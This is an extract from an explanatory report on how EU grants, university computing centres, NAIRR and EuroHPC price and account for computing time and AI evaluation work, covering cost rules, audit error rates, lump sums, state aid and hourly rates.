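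Horizon 2020 also let owners of very large facilities charge the facility's capital and running costs directly, once the Commission had vetted their costing method. The facility had to be worth at least €20 million and make up at least three-quarters of the organisation's fixed assets. A dedicated supercomputing institute might qualify, but a university with an equally expensive machine probably would not, because its lecture halls and other buildings also count as fixed assets.

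### Access for outside researchers

The EU also pays research facilities to admit outside users, often from other countries, who do not pay for their time. The facility can charge the grant a unit cost for each unit of access, which might be a day in a laboratory or an hour on a machine. The amount is

access cost per unit = average yearly cost of providing access ÷ average yearly units of access

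with both averages taken over the previous two years. The costs include operating staff, maintenance, energy and help for users. They leave out investment in the facility itself, on the reasoning that a government has already paid for the building and the instruments.

That reasoning works for a telescope, but for AI chips it leaves out nearly all of the cost. Suppose running costs make up €2 million of the 1,000-chip centre's €20 million yearly cost, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of roughly one-tenth for a large data centre. At 90% use, the access payment would be about €0.25 per chip-hour, against a full cost of €2.54. A centre whose government bought the chips could afford to take part because the payment would cover its running costs, but a centre that has to replace its own chips every few years would lose money on every hour of access it provided.

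Past accounts determine the price, so the grant doesn't record what the facility spends on the users it admits. If they need more help than earlier users, the facility bears the extra cost. If they need less, it keeps the difference. An underused facility also starts with a higher price, because it spread its past costs over fewer hours. At 50% use, the same centre's payment would be about €0.46.

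### Errors in claims

Every year the European Court of Auditors, the EU's independent auditor, estimates the error rate in EU spending, meaning the share paid out against the rules. Its staff check a random sample of claims against the records, and they treat a rate above 2% as material. An error means that a payment broke a rule, which is not the same as fraud or waste.

For the part of the EU budget that is mostly research, the error rate was 3.2% in 2024 and 3.3% in 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *Annual audit of errors in EU spending* (2025). On a grant the size of the one in the example, 3.2% would be €14,000. The auditors' 2024 sample of 99 research projects is small compared with the programme. More than 4,300 Horizon Europe grants were signed in 2025 and 19,500 since the programme began, according to a Commission control report published by the Council of the EU.

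*European court auditors has published its annual report 2024 financial year* (2025), from Turkey's Horizon Europe office, Ufuk Avrupa, gives the breakdown. Of the 99 projects, 65 were from Horizon 2020 and 34 from Horizon Europe. The auditors found quantifiable errors in 26 projects and errors in staff costs in 24. Staff costs were therefore by far the most common problem, although counts of projects don't show how much of the misspent money went to them.

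Such errors can easily happen even when staff record their time honestly. If the centre in the example divided its employees' yearly cost by the 200 days they actually worked, rather than the 215 in the rules, the daily rate would be €430 instead of €400. Over 600 days, the centre would overclaim €18,000, plus 25% for overhead.

Horizon Europe was meant to fix errors in staff costs by replacing Horizon 2020's hourly rates, which allowed several ways of counting a year's productive hours, with a daily rate. The auditors found no significant difference between the two programmes in 2024. They reached the same conclusion in their audit of the EU's research partnerships for 2025, described in Capital's *Cercetarea UE, sub lupa auditorilor* (2026), a Romanian news report. The twelve partnerships pay out around €4 billion a year in fields that include supercomputing and AI, and their grant holders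 were still using wrong staff rates and claiming ineligible expenses.

*The devil in the details* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the error rate for the whole EU budget rose from 3.6% in 2024 to 3.8% in 2025. Research funding accounts for little of that. The highest rates were in regional development funding (6.6%) and in agriculture and the environment (3.9%). The Commission uses a different method and gets different estimates, which the auditors regard as minimum figures.

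The rate can also understate how many mistakes the claims contain. In Ufuk Avrupa's *European court auditors has published 2023 annual report* (2024), the same office notes that high inflation had led grant holders to declare higher costs, which created a buffer for ineligible ones. Suppose a centre with a maximum grant of €437,500 declares costs of €470,000, of which €20,000 is ineligible. Its eligible costs are still €450,000, so it is owed the maximum either way and the mistake costs the EU nothing.

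A low error rate also doesn't show whether the work was worth the money. A centre that spent 600 days on a 450-day job would add nothing to the error rate if it filled in its declarations correctly.

### Lump sums

A growing number of EU grants avoid staff-cost errors by paying lump sums, which require no cost statements or declarations of days worked. Applicants submit a detailed budget, independent experts judge whether it is reasonable, and the grant then fixes a sum for each work package (a group of related tasks). The Commission pays that sum when the consortium has completed the package. If a package is unfinished when the project ends, the Commission can pay part of its sum.

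A lump sum is a fixed price, so the centre gains by finishing early. If it completes the evaluation in 450 days instead of 600 and moves its staff to other paid work, it saves €60,000 in wages on the project. Under a lump sum, it keeps that €60,000. Under actual costs, it claims €75,000 less, because the overhead payment falls along with the wages, so it is €15,000 worse off unless its real overhead also falls.

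Payment depends on doing the work and not on getting a particular result. This suits evaluation, because a team that looks for a dangerous ability and finds none is still paid. But any fixed price rewards cutting corners, and the main protection against this is the Commission's check that each work package is complete. Its technical reviewer therefore has to be able to spot a team that planned 40 runs of a test and did only 15.

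Lump sums also make each partner's payment depend on the others' work. If five organisations share a work package and one is late, the other four normally wait for their money. Large institutes can manage that more easily than an evaluator with three months' salaries in the bank. Applicants can reduce the risk by splitting the work into smaller packages, but this creates more deliverables to write and check.

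The Commission's 2024 assessment of its lump-sum grants was broadly favourable. It found that they reduce administrative work for grant holders and, by removing cost claims, prevent errors in those claims. Both points seem right, but a lower error rate doesn't show that the grants are better value, because it would fall even if the Commission paid more for the same work. The assessment also drew partly on surveys of participants, who have obvious reasons to like a grant with fewer audits.

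The auditors worry about what replaces the cost check. Their best-documented case is the EU's pandemic recovery fund, which pays member states for reaching agreed milestones instead of repaying their costs. The Brussels Times reports that the auditors found payments to nine countries that had not satisfactorily met milestones or targets, and payment requests for 2025 in which governments had changed targets without explanation. Tony Murphy, the Court's president, said that paying the same amount for less "obviously means less value for money" and that costs need accurate estimates and validation.

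The same problem applies to research grants, although a consortium has much less power to rewrite its targets than a government has under a national recovery plan. If an evaluator's hardest test proves too difficult and the parties agree to drop it halfway through, the lump sum should fall, and somebody has to work out by how much without any record of what the test would have cost. This matters now because the EU is writing the rules for its 2028–2034 research programme. The auditors published their opinion on the proposal in January 2026, and *European Court of Auditors urges EU legislators to improve the clarity* (Zilli and Lazarovici, 2026) reports that they asked for clearer and more transparent rules.

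Under a lump sum, the EU does not record the real cost of the work. The grant holder keeps its ordinary company accounts but has no duty to show what the project cost, so the only cost figures in the file are the estimates the applicant made before the start. Experts can check those estimates against pay data the Commission collected from earlier grants based on actual costs. If lump sums replace most of those grants, the data will become more outdated each year, and applicants will know more about real costs than the experts who check their budgets. Medicare, by contrast, still collects the cost reports behind its price weights.

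### The AI testing and experimentation facilities

The EU's four AI testing and experimentation facilities, which cover health, farming and food, manufacturing, and cities, are funded by grants and also charge users. Each is a network of sites in several countries where developers, mostly small firms, can test an AI product in realistic conditions, such as a robot in a working field or diagnostic software in a hospital. They don't test the most capable general models for dangerous abilities. The projects began in 2023 with five years of funding and a combined budget of more than €220 million. The EU's Digital Europe programme pays half of the eligible cost, and national governments and the partners pay the rest.

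Users also pay fees, and small firms usually get a discount. Under EU law, a discount funded with public money can count as state aid, a benefit to one company that may distort competition. The facility therefore has to fit each discount under a legal exemption. The exemption for small amounts of aid (de minimis aid) lets a company receive up to €300,000 over three years from one member state. Another exemption, for small and medium-sized firms, allows discounts of up to 100% on innovation support services, with a limit of €220,000 over three years under the 2023 version of the rules.

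Suppose a test has direct costs of €14,000 and real overhead of €6,000, so the full cost is €20,000. A small firm gets an 80% discount and pays €4,000. With the 7% flat rate for overhead, the eligible cost is €14,980, and the EU and the national government each pay half of that.

| Who pays for the test | Amount |
|---|---|
| EU grant | €7,490 |
| National grant | €7,490 |
| Small firm's fee | €4,000 |
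| The facility itself | €1,020 |

The facility loses €1,020 on each test and would break even with a fee of €5,020, a discount of about 75%. State aid is measured differently, as the gap between what the firm pays and the market price. Where a service has no market price, the usual substitute is its full cost plus a reasonable margin. Even without a margin, the firm receives €16,000 of aid on each test, more than the two grants paid. Eighteen tests would use €288,000 of the firm's €300,000 allowance.

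The same facility needs one definition of cost for its grant and another for its discounts. The second is stricter about overhead, so a grant holder that never works out its real overhead can't properly calculate the aid it gives through discounts. Overstating the full cost uses up the recipient firm's allowance faster, while understating it makes the discount look smaller than it is and leaves room for more discounts.

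A large company that pays the full €20,000 for a test receives no aid, but the grants could still pay for costs that its fee has already covered. Digital Europe requires for-profit grant holders to declare such fees as income, and the Commission deducts any surplus over costs from the grant. Public bodies and nonprofits, which run many of the sites, don't face the same deduction.

The heavy discounts also make it hard to tell how much firms value the tests. A firm that pays €4,000 for a €20,000 test shows only that the test is worth at least €4,000 to it. When the five years end, governments will have to renew the grants or find out how many of these firms would pay full price.

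## Public computing centres that charge by the hour

A university centre uses its own accounts to calculate the chip-hour charge it can claim on an EU grant. Many public centres publish such charges as a price list, and some also sell to outsiders. Centres leave out different costs, usually because another public budget has already paid them, so their prices are hard to compare.

### From a year's costs to an hourly rate

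The calculation is one division:

hourly rate = yearly costs included in the rate ÷ chip-hours the centre expects to sell

KTH, a public university in Stockholm, lists typical costs in *Economy and fees*, its guidance on charging for shared research equipment. They are staff, premises, depreciation, service agreements, electricity, consumables and overhead. A centre can leave out any cost that someone else pays.

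In this example, a university centre bought 200 chips, with their servers and network, for $9 million and expects them to last five years. Users buy 1.2 million chip-hours a year, about 68% of what the centre could supply. Each row of the table adds one cost to the rate.

| Costs included in the rate | Yearly total | Rate per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0.3m | $0.25 |
| Electricity and staff | $1.2m | $1.00 |
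| The same, plus depreciation of the machine | $3.0m | $2.50 |
| The same, plus building and administration | $3.6m | $3.00 |

All four rates are for the same centre. The second would be appropriate if a government grant had paid for the machine, and the fourth is the full cost. Someone who sees a rate of $1.00 at one centre and $3.00 at another can't tell from the price which one is better run.

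### Four price lists

Norway is the clearest case because it publishes several of these rates side by side. Sigma2, the company that runs the country's national supercomputers, sets them in its *User contribution model (Pricing)*, in force since October 2025. Research projects that win time from Sigma2's allocation committee pay 5.6 kroner per GPU-hour towards operating costs. Non-commercial projects that need dedicated capacity pay 15.2 kroner, which also covers capital costs. Companies pay a market price of 35 kroner.

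The capital part of the dedicated price is therefore 9.6 kroner per GPU-hour, and the equivalent for ordinary processors is 0.04 kroner per core-hour. That seems to be enough to buy the machine. According to Sigma2's *Årsrapport 2025* (2026), its annual report, the Olivia supercomputer cost 225 million kroner and opened with 304 GPUs and 64,512 processor cores. If every chip and core were busy all year and every user paid the capital part, Sigma2 would collect about 48 million kroner a year and recover the purchase price in a little under five years. Sigma2 puts the usual life of a supercomputer at five to six years. (This is only a rough check, since Sigma2 counts an hour differently for each generation of GPU.)

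Most users don't pay the capital part. The Research Council of Norway's *Vedlegg F*, a paper on how to fund national supercomputing, explains that competitive grants have covered all of Sigma2's investments. The Research Council also gave Sigma2 50 million kroner a year towards running costs. The four largest research universities gave about 53 million, which covers much of their own researchers' use. So even the 5.6 kroner operating cost is subsidised.

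The Edinburgh International Data Facility (EIDF) has simpler pricing. On its price list of 9 November 2026, an hour on an H100, a widely used NVIDIA AI chip, costs £1.97 for public bodies and universities and twice that, £3.94, for everyone else. The list doesn't itemise the costs behind the price, but EIDF warns that prices will change with inflation, energy costs and hardware replacement, so the price probably covers power and at least some of the cost of new machines. The UK and Scottish governments fund the facility.

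To get the lower price, an organisation must be on the UK's list of bodies eligible for public research grants, or be both a public body and a non-profit. A private charity that tests AI models would normally pay £3.94 unless it is on that list. In New Zealand, the same charity would qualify for the cheaper rate, which is open to any not-for-profit.

New Zealand's national research computing service, NeSI, became part of a government-owned company, REANNZ, in July 2025. NeSI's *Pricing*, dated June 2025 and still current in August 2026, lists rates of NZ$0.90 per GPU-hour for public and not-for-profit users and NZ$1.00 for companies. The rates are the same for an H100, an older A100 and a small L4. Those chips cost very different amounts to buy, so the hourly rates can't be tracking each chip's purchase price.

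NeSI's queue distinguishes between GPU models. According to NeSI's *What Is an Allocation?*, an hour counts as 162 units on an H100, 36 on an A100 and 8 on an L4, and projects that have used more units get lower priority. For researchers, the main drawback of using an H100 is therefore a longer wait for their next job. Taxpayers pay much of the financial cost. MBIE's *eResearch Infrastructure Platform*, a page from the business ministry, puts government funding at NZ$69.65 million over five years from July 2025, which also has to support the national research network.

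Caltech's *Rates*, which changed recently, counted an H100 hour as 120 units as of June 2026, where one unit is an hour on one ordinary processor core. A research group pays $0.012 a unit for the first $6,400 it spends in a year, so an H100 hour costs $1.44. The price falls to $0.007 a unit ($0.84 per H100 hour) for spending between $6,400 and $24,000, and to $0.006 a unit ($0.72 per H100 hour) above that. A group that uses 10,000 H100 hours in a year pays about $11,070, an average of $1.11 an hour.

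The previous list, Caltech's *Rate Structure*, counted an hour on any GPU as 10 units, at $0.014 a unit for small users and $0.005 for large ones. An H100 hour would have cost between $0.05 and $0.14 at those rates. The server model in the first section puts the electricity alone at about $0.19, so users may not have been paying enough to cover even the power. Changing the number of units per GPU hour raised the price at least tenfold, though the chip's performance stayed the same.

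| Centre | Research price per chip-hour | Who pays more | Costs in the research price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma2 | 5.6 kroner | Dedicated projects (15.2), companies (35) | Part of operating costs, no purchase |
| EIDF | £1.97 | Companies and most private non-profits (£3.94) | Not itemised, but energy and new hardware affect it |
| NeSI | NZ$0.90 | Companies (NZ$1.00) | Not itemised, with heavy public funding |
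| Caltech | $1.44, falling to $0.72 | Groups that buy little | Not itemised |

At rough exchange rates of 10 kroner, £0.77 and NZ$1.67 to the US dollar, the research prices are about $0.56 at Sigma2, $2.56 at EIDF and $0.54 at NeSI. The server model in the first section put the cost at $1.90 to $2.40 per busy hour. Only EIDF's research price is that high, though Sigma2's dedicated price of about $1.52 comes fairly close. Prices at US universities vary just as much. NERC, an academic cloud in New England, charged $6.04 for an H100 hour in September 2025, which included a large share of a server's processors and memory.

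EIDF bills for the resources a project uses, whatever it requested, while Sigma2 bills a project with reserved processors for the whole reservation, even if they sit idle. EIDF doesn't guarantee its price. Users pay the price at the time they use the machine, according to the *EIDF Drop-In review* (2026) from EPCC, the supercomputing centre that runs the facility. A project with £20,000 gets about 10,150 H100 hours at today's price, and about 920 fewer if the price rises by 10%.

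### The US rule for university centres

US universities that charge federal grants for computing time must follow a federal cost rule, 2 CFR 200.468. *Specialized service facilities*, the rule's text in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), covers computing facilities along with wind tunnels and nuclear reactors. Where the costs are large enough to matter, a centre must charge each grant for its actual use, from a schedule of rates that meets two conditions.

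The first condition is that the rates recover only the aggregate cost of the service, normally its direct costs plus a share of indirect costs. Because this applies to the service as a whole, one user can pay a bit more than their hours cost and another a bit less. Federal money that has already paid for part of the facility is subtracted from the total, so that the government doesn't pay for the same equipment twice. If a federal grant had bought half of the $9 million machine in the example, depreciation in the rate would fall by $0.9 million a year and the full-cost rate would drop from $3.00 to $2.25.

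The second condition is that the rates don't discriminate between federal grants and the university's other activities, including internal use. The centre can't charge federal grants $3.00 and use the proceeds to let unfunded doctoral students pay $1.00. If the university wants to help the students, it has to cover the $2.00 difference from other funds.

Because the comparison is with the university's own activities, a surcharge on outsiders appears to be allowed. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC), part of the University of California, charges users within the university system $0.0352 a unit on one of its clusters and others $0.0563, according to SDSC's *TSCC Hotel*. It is a bit less clear whether volume discounts like Caltech's are allowed, because even when the same tiers apply to everybody, a small federal project can pay twice as much per hour as a large group pays for its last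 hours.

This version of the rule was in force in August 2026. On 29 May, the government had published proposed changes to Part 200, the wider rulebook. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) compares them with the current text.

### What break-even rates do to costs and prices

A centre that charges break-even rates has little financial reason to save. If the manager of the example centre cuts staff and electricity costs by $240,000 a year, the full-cost rate falls from $3.00 to $2.80, and users and their funders get all of the saving. In the payment formula, s is close to 1 and there is no fee. The manager may well have other reasons to save, such as concern for the users or the centre's reputation.

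Researchers who find the campus rate too high can go to a commercial cloud, which puts some pressure on the centre to keep its rate down. But this works badly when the centre's costs are mostly fixed, because every user who leaves raises the rate for those who stay.

The US rule adds to the problem by requiring centres to adjust their rates at least every two years to account for any surplus or shortfall from earlier periods. Suppose the example centre sets its rate at $3.00 and sells 1.0 million hours instead of 1.2 million. It collects $3.0 million, but its costs stay close to $3.6 million, leaving it about $0.6 million short. If it expects the same use next year, it has to recover $4.2 million from 1.0 million hours, so the rate rises to $4.20. If that price reduces use to 0.9 million hours, the rate has to rise to $4.47 the following year.

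A busy year has the opposite effect. If the centre sells 1.4 million hours, it has a surplus of $0.6 million, and the next rate is $2.14. The price therefore rises when chips are idle and falls when there is a queue, while a seller trying to fill a machine would do the reverse. A two-year adjustment period lets the centre spread out a shortfall. The university can also break the cycle by writing off the shortfall, but then it pays for the idle chips.

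The rule also makes it hard to save for a better machine. A centre can recover the price of the old machine through depreciation over its life, but it can't deliberately run up a surplus from federal users to buy a more expensive successor. Sigma2 can save its surpluses, and at the end of 2023 it held 147.8 million kroner in reserve, including 92 million earmarked for Olivia. Centres that start out with a free machine face the same problem later. South Dakota State University's *HPC Cluster Resource Allocation and Cost Recovery Model* describes a move to partial charging to fund future replacements, with free use for teaching and small projects up to a limit.

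The Research Council of Norway compared several ways of paying for its supercomputers on these grounds. It rated full user payment highest for cost discipline and lowest for stability, because income would vary with demand and the centre could lose key staff in a bad year. It rated full state funding lowest for cost discipline, since users who pay nothing have little reason to economise, and highest for stability. The paper recommends a mix in which the state covers most of the investment and users contribute to operating costs. This recommendation is a judgement by planners rather than a measurement, but it fits the arithmetic above, since a charge of 5.6 kroner still gives users some reason not to waste hours and the rate doesn't have to rise sharply when use falls.

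(The paper also raises a cost that is easy to forget. If a reorganised Sigma2 had to add value-added tax to its charges, universities could reclaim little of it, and computing time would become more expensive without the centre earning anything extra.)

Low prices don't guarantee that a public computing centre will attract the users it is meant for. MBIE's *Infrastructure and Related Services to Support New Zealand’s eResearch Future* (2022), by an expert panel, found it "troubling" that the country's heavily subsidised services struggled to attract important intended users. The panel thought many institutions lacked the skills to use supercomputers. It also complained that NeSI's partners contributed staff in kind, which left the service's real costs "quite obscure".

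### Overhead on cloud time, but not on machines

When a US researcher buys computing time with a federal grant, the university usually charges overhead on the purchase. Universities normally don't charge overhead on equipment. At a 55% overhead rate, $100,000 of cloud time therefore costs the grant $155,000, while a $100,000 server costs it $100,000.

Overhead charged on cloud time can easily reverse a sensible decision to rent. Suppose a laboratory needs 60,000 chip-hours for one project. At the reserved Amazon price from the first section ($3.93), the time costs $235,800. An eight-chip server with networking and storage costs about $336,000, so renting saves about $100,000. With overhead, the cloud bill rises to about $365,000, so the laboratory buys the server instead. It keeps the server afterwards, but that is worth something only if it has more work for it.

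The university also earns $129,690 of overhead on the cloud contract and nothing on a purchased server, even though the contract uses little of its space or electricity and the server needs a room, power, cooling and someone to repair it. This gives the university a reason to favour the cloud contract, much as hospitals after 1983 had a reason to favour whichever type of spending Medicare still reimbursed separately.

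Universities differ in which computing costs they charge overhead on. The University of New Mexico's computing centre exempts major equipment and the racks and power supplies that go with it, but charges overhead on grant-funded staff support (UNM CARC, *Premium research computing services*). Under the "condo" option at Washington University in St. Louis, a researcher buys a machine up front and pays the centre a fixed annual fee to maintain it (WashU CHPC, *What are the FY25 rates?*). This puts purchased machines in a proper data centre but doesn't remove the incentive to buy them.

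A university can charge a grant overhead on campus chip-hours, as it can on cloud computing. This would raise the example centre's rate from $3.00 to $4.65, even though the $3.00 already includes $0.50 for the building and administration. The university has to keep those costs out of its general overhead rate, or the government pays for them twice.

Some universities have tried to remove the distortion. The University of California San Diego exempts time on the SDSC cluster mentioned above from its overhead. According to SDSC's *Service Rates*, normal overhead rules still apply to Expanse, a larger machine also at the centre, where a GPU unit costs $1.753 within the university system. At a 55% overhead rate that would be $2.72.

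An exemption means that a university with a 55% overhead rate gives up $550,000 a year if its researchers spend $1 million of grant money a year on computing. At Florida State University, the computing centre takes the loss instead. According to FSU RCC's *Service Pricing*, the centre's direct charge and the university's overhead add up to the listed price on federally funded purchases. For consulting at $55 an hour, and assuming a 55% rate, the centre would get $35.48 and the university $19.52. The researcher pays the same as anyone else, but if the listed price only just covered the centre's costs, the centre has to find another $19.52 for each hour.

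### Donated compute in the United States

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) does not charge hourly rates. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of university science outside medicine, launched it as a pilot in January 2024. It matches researchers and students with computing time that companies and federal agencies contribute. By August 2026 it listed 840 research projects, according to a comparison of national programmes on veda.ng.

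The NSF estimates that companies and other private partners contributed about $100 million in kind over the first two years. NVIDIA's share was $30 million in computing time and software, and Microsoft's was $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud. These estimates aren't audited the way ordinary public spending is, and the total doesn't distinguish between the computing time's market price and its cost to the donor.

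That difference can be large. A cloud credit is money off the seller's list prices, so its face value reflects those prices. If a company gives $20 million of credits and researchers spend them on chips at $6.88 an hour, the lowest on-demand price per chip in the first section, they get about 2.9 million chip-hours.

| Basis for valuing the 2.9 million hours | Value |
|---|---|
| On-demand price ($6.88) | $20.0m |
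| Reserved price ($3.93) | $11.4m |
| Cost per busy hour at 90% use ($1.90) | $5.5m |
| Electricity for chips that would otherwise be idle (about $0.20) | $0.6m |

A government estimating the cost of replacing the gift should probably use the reserved price, since a large buyer would rarely pay on-demand rates. If the donor had spare chips, the gift's cost to the donor is closer to one of the last two figures. Sigma2 also has to choose how to value the computing time it contributes to EU projects. It uses the rate of 15.2 kroner an hour, which includes capital costs, although an ordinary research project pays 5.6 kroner for the same hour.

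The NAIRR pilot buys no chips, so the owners of the machines pay the running costs. Companies that give credits pay for the power and staff behind them, and federal agencies contribute time on machines that their own budgets already support. In 2026 users still paid no fee that would cover an operator's cost of taking on another project.

An operator in that position is most willing to donate time when its chips are idle and an hour costs it 20 cents. When paying customers want the same chips, donating an hour means losing a sale. The comparison on veda.ng makes the same point from the researchers' side, noting that queues for donated time can shrink when private demand is high. Universities also need the help most when chips are scarce.

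## EuroHPC supercomputers, paid for by sharing costs

The EU pays part of the cost of a supercomputer and receives a matching share of its time, whereas NAIRR uses time donated by the machines' owners. The EU does this through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a public body in Luxembourg whose members are the EU, the participating countries and private partners from industry and research.

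EuroHPC began with general scientific supercomputers and now uses the same method for AI Factories, which combine a supercomputer suited to training AI models with a data centre and staff who help people use it. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025), EuroHPC chose seven hosts for AI Factories in December 2024 and awarded them about €765 million of EU money. The EU normally pays at most half, so the total cost is probably at least €1.5 billion. The most advanced sites will have up to 25,000 AI chips, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (November 2025). A site with 25,000 chips could supply 219 million chip-hours a year if every chip ran all the time.

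*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* raised the ceiling on the EU's contribution to EuroHPC from €3.08 billion to €4.12 billion in January 2026. That money also pays for quantum computers and research grants, and the participating countries must together contribute at least as much.

### Shares of cost and shares of time

EuroHPC's founding regulation, 2021/1173 (on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database), limits how much the EU can pay towards each type of machine. In 2024, *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/1732* amended it to add machines designed mainly for AI.

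| Type of machine | EU share of purchase | EU share of running costs | EU's maximum share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end (at least 10^18 calculations a second) | Up to 50% | Up to 50% | 50% |
| AI-optimised | Up to 50% | Up to 50% | 50% |
| Mid-range | Up to 35% | Up to 35% | 35% |
| Industrial-grade | Up to 35% | None | 35% |

The country that hosts the machine, or a group of countries, pays the costs the EU doesn't cover and gets the remaining time. For an industrial-grade machine, a group of companies pays those costs instead. For the other three types, the EU's share of the time equals its share of the total cost of ownership, which is the purchase price plus the operating costs until EuroHPC sells, scraps or hands over the machine.

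Suppose an AI-optimised machine has 2,000 chips, costs €80 million to buy and €8 million a year to run, and operates for five years. The EU pays the maximum share.

| | EU | Host country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | €40m | €40m | €80m |
| Running costs over five years | €20m | €20m | €40m |
| Total cost of ownership | €60m | €60m | €120m |
| Chip-hours available | 43.8m | 43.8m | 87.6m |

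Each side pays €1.37 per available chip-hour, though the real figure would be somewhat higher because repairs take chips offline. If the EU paid half of the purchase but only a quarter of the running costs, it would contribute €50 million (41.7% of the total) and get 36.5 million chip-hours. Nobody has to negotiate an hourly price, because each side's share of the costs determines its share of the time.

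The EU gets a better deal on an industrial-grade machine, because its share of the time depends only on the purchase price. If the machine in the example were industrial-grade, the EU would pay €28 million for 30.7 million hours, or €0.91 an hour. The companies would pay €92 million for the other 56.9 million hours, or €1.62 an hour, because they would also pay to run the EU's hours.

This split creates the same problem as the hospitals had in 1983. Suppose a more efficient model of the machine costs €1 million more and saves €0.8 million in electricity. The companies would pay €0.65 million of the extra price and keep the whole saving, so they would choose that model even though it raises the total cost by €0.2 million. The AI-optimised category avoids this problem when the EU pays the same share of both kinds of cost.

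### Which running costs count

A national computing centre usually operates the machine for EuroHPC. The regulation's brief definition of operating costs includes maintenance. The 2024 amendment added support services for AI users, which can include help with algorithms and with testing and evaluating models. A host can therefore share the cost of its support staff with the EU.

An applicant to host a machine has to estimate its running costs over its whole life and propose a way to verify them. Under the regulation, hosts must keep the EuroHPC machine functionally separate from their other computers, and physically separate as far as possible. They must also set up a certified audit of the operating costs and of users' time on the machine, and send EuroHPC an audit report by 31 January each year.

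Some costs are still hard to separate. Suppose a host also runs a national machine, and the same staff look after both for €2 million a year. The EuroHPC machine uses 75% of the electricity but has half of the users. Splitting the staff cost by electricity use assigns €1.5 million to the EuroHPC machine, while splitting it by users assigns €1 million. Both methods are defensible, but the EU's half would differ by €250,000 a year.

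After at least five years, EuroHPC can transfer an AI-optimised machine to the host, which then has to pay its residual value. That value depends on the machine's assumed life. If the €80 million is written off evenly over five years, the host gets a working machine for nothing. If it is written off evenly over seven years, the host owes about €22.9 million for a transfer at five years. The hosting agreement therefore has to set out how to calculate the residual value.

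### Contributions in kind

A country can contribute money or cover the host's running costs, which counts as a contribution in kind. Under the regulation, the in-kind contribution equals those costs minus any EU money. In the example, the host spends €8 million a year and gets €4 million from the EU, so the country reports a contribution of €4 million.

The calculation follows each organisation's usual accounting practices and its country's accounting standards, so hosts in two countries may report different values for similar work. An independent auditor has to certify the costs, and EuroHPC can check the valuation method if the certificate leaves any doubt.

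Companies contribute in kind through their work on EuroHPC research projects. A company's contribution is its eligible costs, defined much as in other EU grants, minus all public funding. Suppose a chip designer spends €1 million on a project, and EuroHPC and the company's government each repay 35%. Its contribution is €300,000. If it did the same work for €900,000, its contribution would fall to €270,000. A less efficient company therefore appears to contribute more, and a company contributes nothing if public funding covers all its costs.

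The auditors compared what members had reported by the end of 2024 with the targets in the EuroHPC regulations.

| Member | 2014–2020 programmes | 2021–2027 programmes |
|---|---|---|
| EU | €477m of €536m | €915m of €3,151m |
| Participating countries | €232m of €476m | €140m of €2,989m |
| Private members | €20m of €420m | €2.8m of €900m |

The countries' figures are low partly because of how costs are reported. For the older programmes, the auditors found that countries recognise their costs and report them to EuroHPC only when the projects are complete. Of the €232 million, €52 million was hosts' running costs that EuroHPC had not yet validated. The figures also leave out cash that countries pay directly to suppliers and grant holders, so the true contributions are higher. EuroHPC may not know a country's real share until years after the machine opens.

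The companies' shortfall is more serious, and better reporting wouldn't fix it. The European Court of Auditors explains that private members can't take part in buying supercomputers or setting up AI Factories, which make up about 70% of EuroHPC's activities. They can contribute only through innovation projects, which get about 3% of EuroHPC's Horizon Europe money. Horizon Europe originally allotted EuroHPC up to €900 million, and 3% of that is about €27 million. To reach their €900 million target, companies would have to put in roughly €33 for every euro of grants to those projects. The auditors have raised this problem repeatedly, and Capital reports that their audit for 2025 again found private contributions far below target at several of the EU's research partnerships.

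Even so, the auditors did not reject the accounts, and they found EuroHPC's 2024 payments legal and regular in all material respects. Payments can pass an audit even when the value of the partners' contributions is uncertain.

### Free hours and paid hours

The EU's share of the computing time is free for public-sector users, for companies' work on projects funded by Horizon Europe or Digital Europe, and for small and medium-sized firms' own innovation. Experts normally review the proposals. Users have to share what they learn, except for small and medium-sized firms working on their own innovations.

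Other companies pay a market price set by EuroHPC's governing board, and they can use at most 20% of the EU's time. In the example, that is about 1.75 million chip-hours a year. Selling them at €3 each would bring in €5.3 million, more than the €4 million the EU pays towards that year's running costs. The revenue goes to EuroHPC, so the host has little financial reason to look for paying customers. Each country decides how to use its own share of the time.

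AI Factories must also offer dedicated access to start-ups and small and medium-sized firms, and they accept only proposals for trustworthy and ethical AI that are in line with EU values. The machines are mainly for developing and testing large general-purpose models, so an external evaluator could apply, perhaps as a small firm or a public body. But free chip time helps only with models the evaluator can run itself. To test a model that a company keeps on its own servers, the evaluator still needs access from that company and often has to pay for tokens.

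Since January 2026, countries can also lend EuroHPC some of their own time on AI Factories, mainly for start-ups and small firms. These hours don't count as a contribution in kind, so a country gets no credit towards its target for lending them. This is probably because the country has already reported the costs behind the hours and would otherwise get credit twice.

### Putting a value on a free hour

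A firm that pays nothing for its hours receives state aid equal to their full value, so somebody has to put a number on them even though nobody sends a bill. (A university doing open research normally receives no state aid, because the rules cover economic activity.)

State-aid rules clearly apply to free computing time from the host country's share. They normally don't cover money that EU bodies manage themselves, because no national government controls it. But under EuroHPC's regulation, EU funding should still be consistent with state-aid principles.

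Suppose a start-up wants 1,000 chips for a week, or 168,000 chip-hours, as aid under the €300,000 limit for small amounts.

| Value per chip-hour | Aid to the start-up |
|---|---|
| Cost if users take every available hour (€1.37) | €230,000 |
| Cost if users take 70% of the hours (€1.96) | €329,000 |
| Market price (€3.00) | €504,000 |

Only the first value keeps the grant under the limit. The market price is a good choice because commercial clouds sell similar time, and EuroHPC already needs a market price for its paying users. A host could argue that supercomputer time is a different service and use its full cost, but it would then have to choose a level of use. For larger projects, the country would have to rely on another exemption, such as the one for research and development.

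### Who gains from savings and who pays for idle chips

For the AI machine in the example, s in the payment formula is 0.5, because the EU pays half of whatever the machine costs. The host's government pays the other half, and has to promise to do so before EuroHPC selects the host. If the host then cuts running costs by €1 million, the EU and the national government each save €500,000 and the host keeps nothing.

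The government has more reason to care, but it may also like the arrangement, because it would pay only €500,000 of the €1 million a year that ten extra support staff cost if EuroHPC accepts them as part of the running costs.

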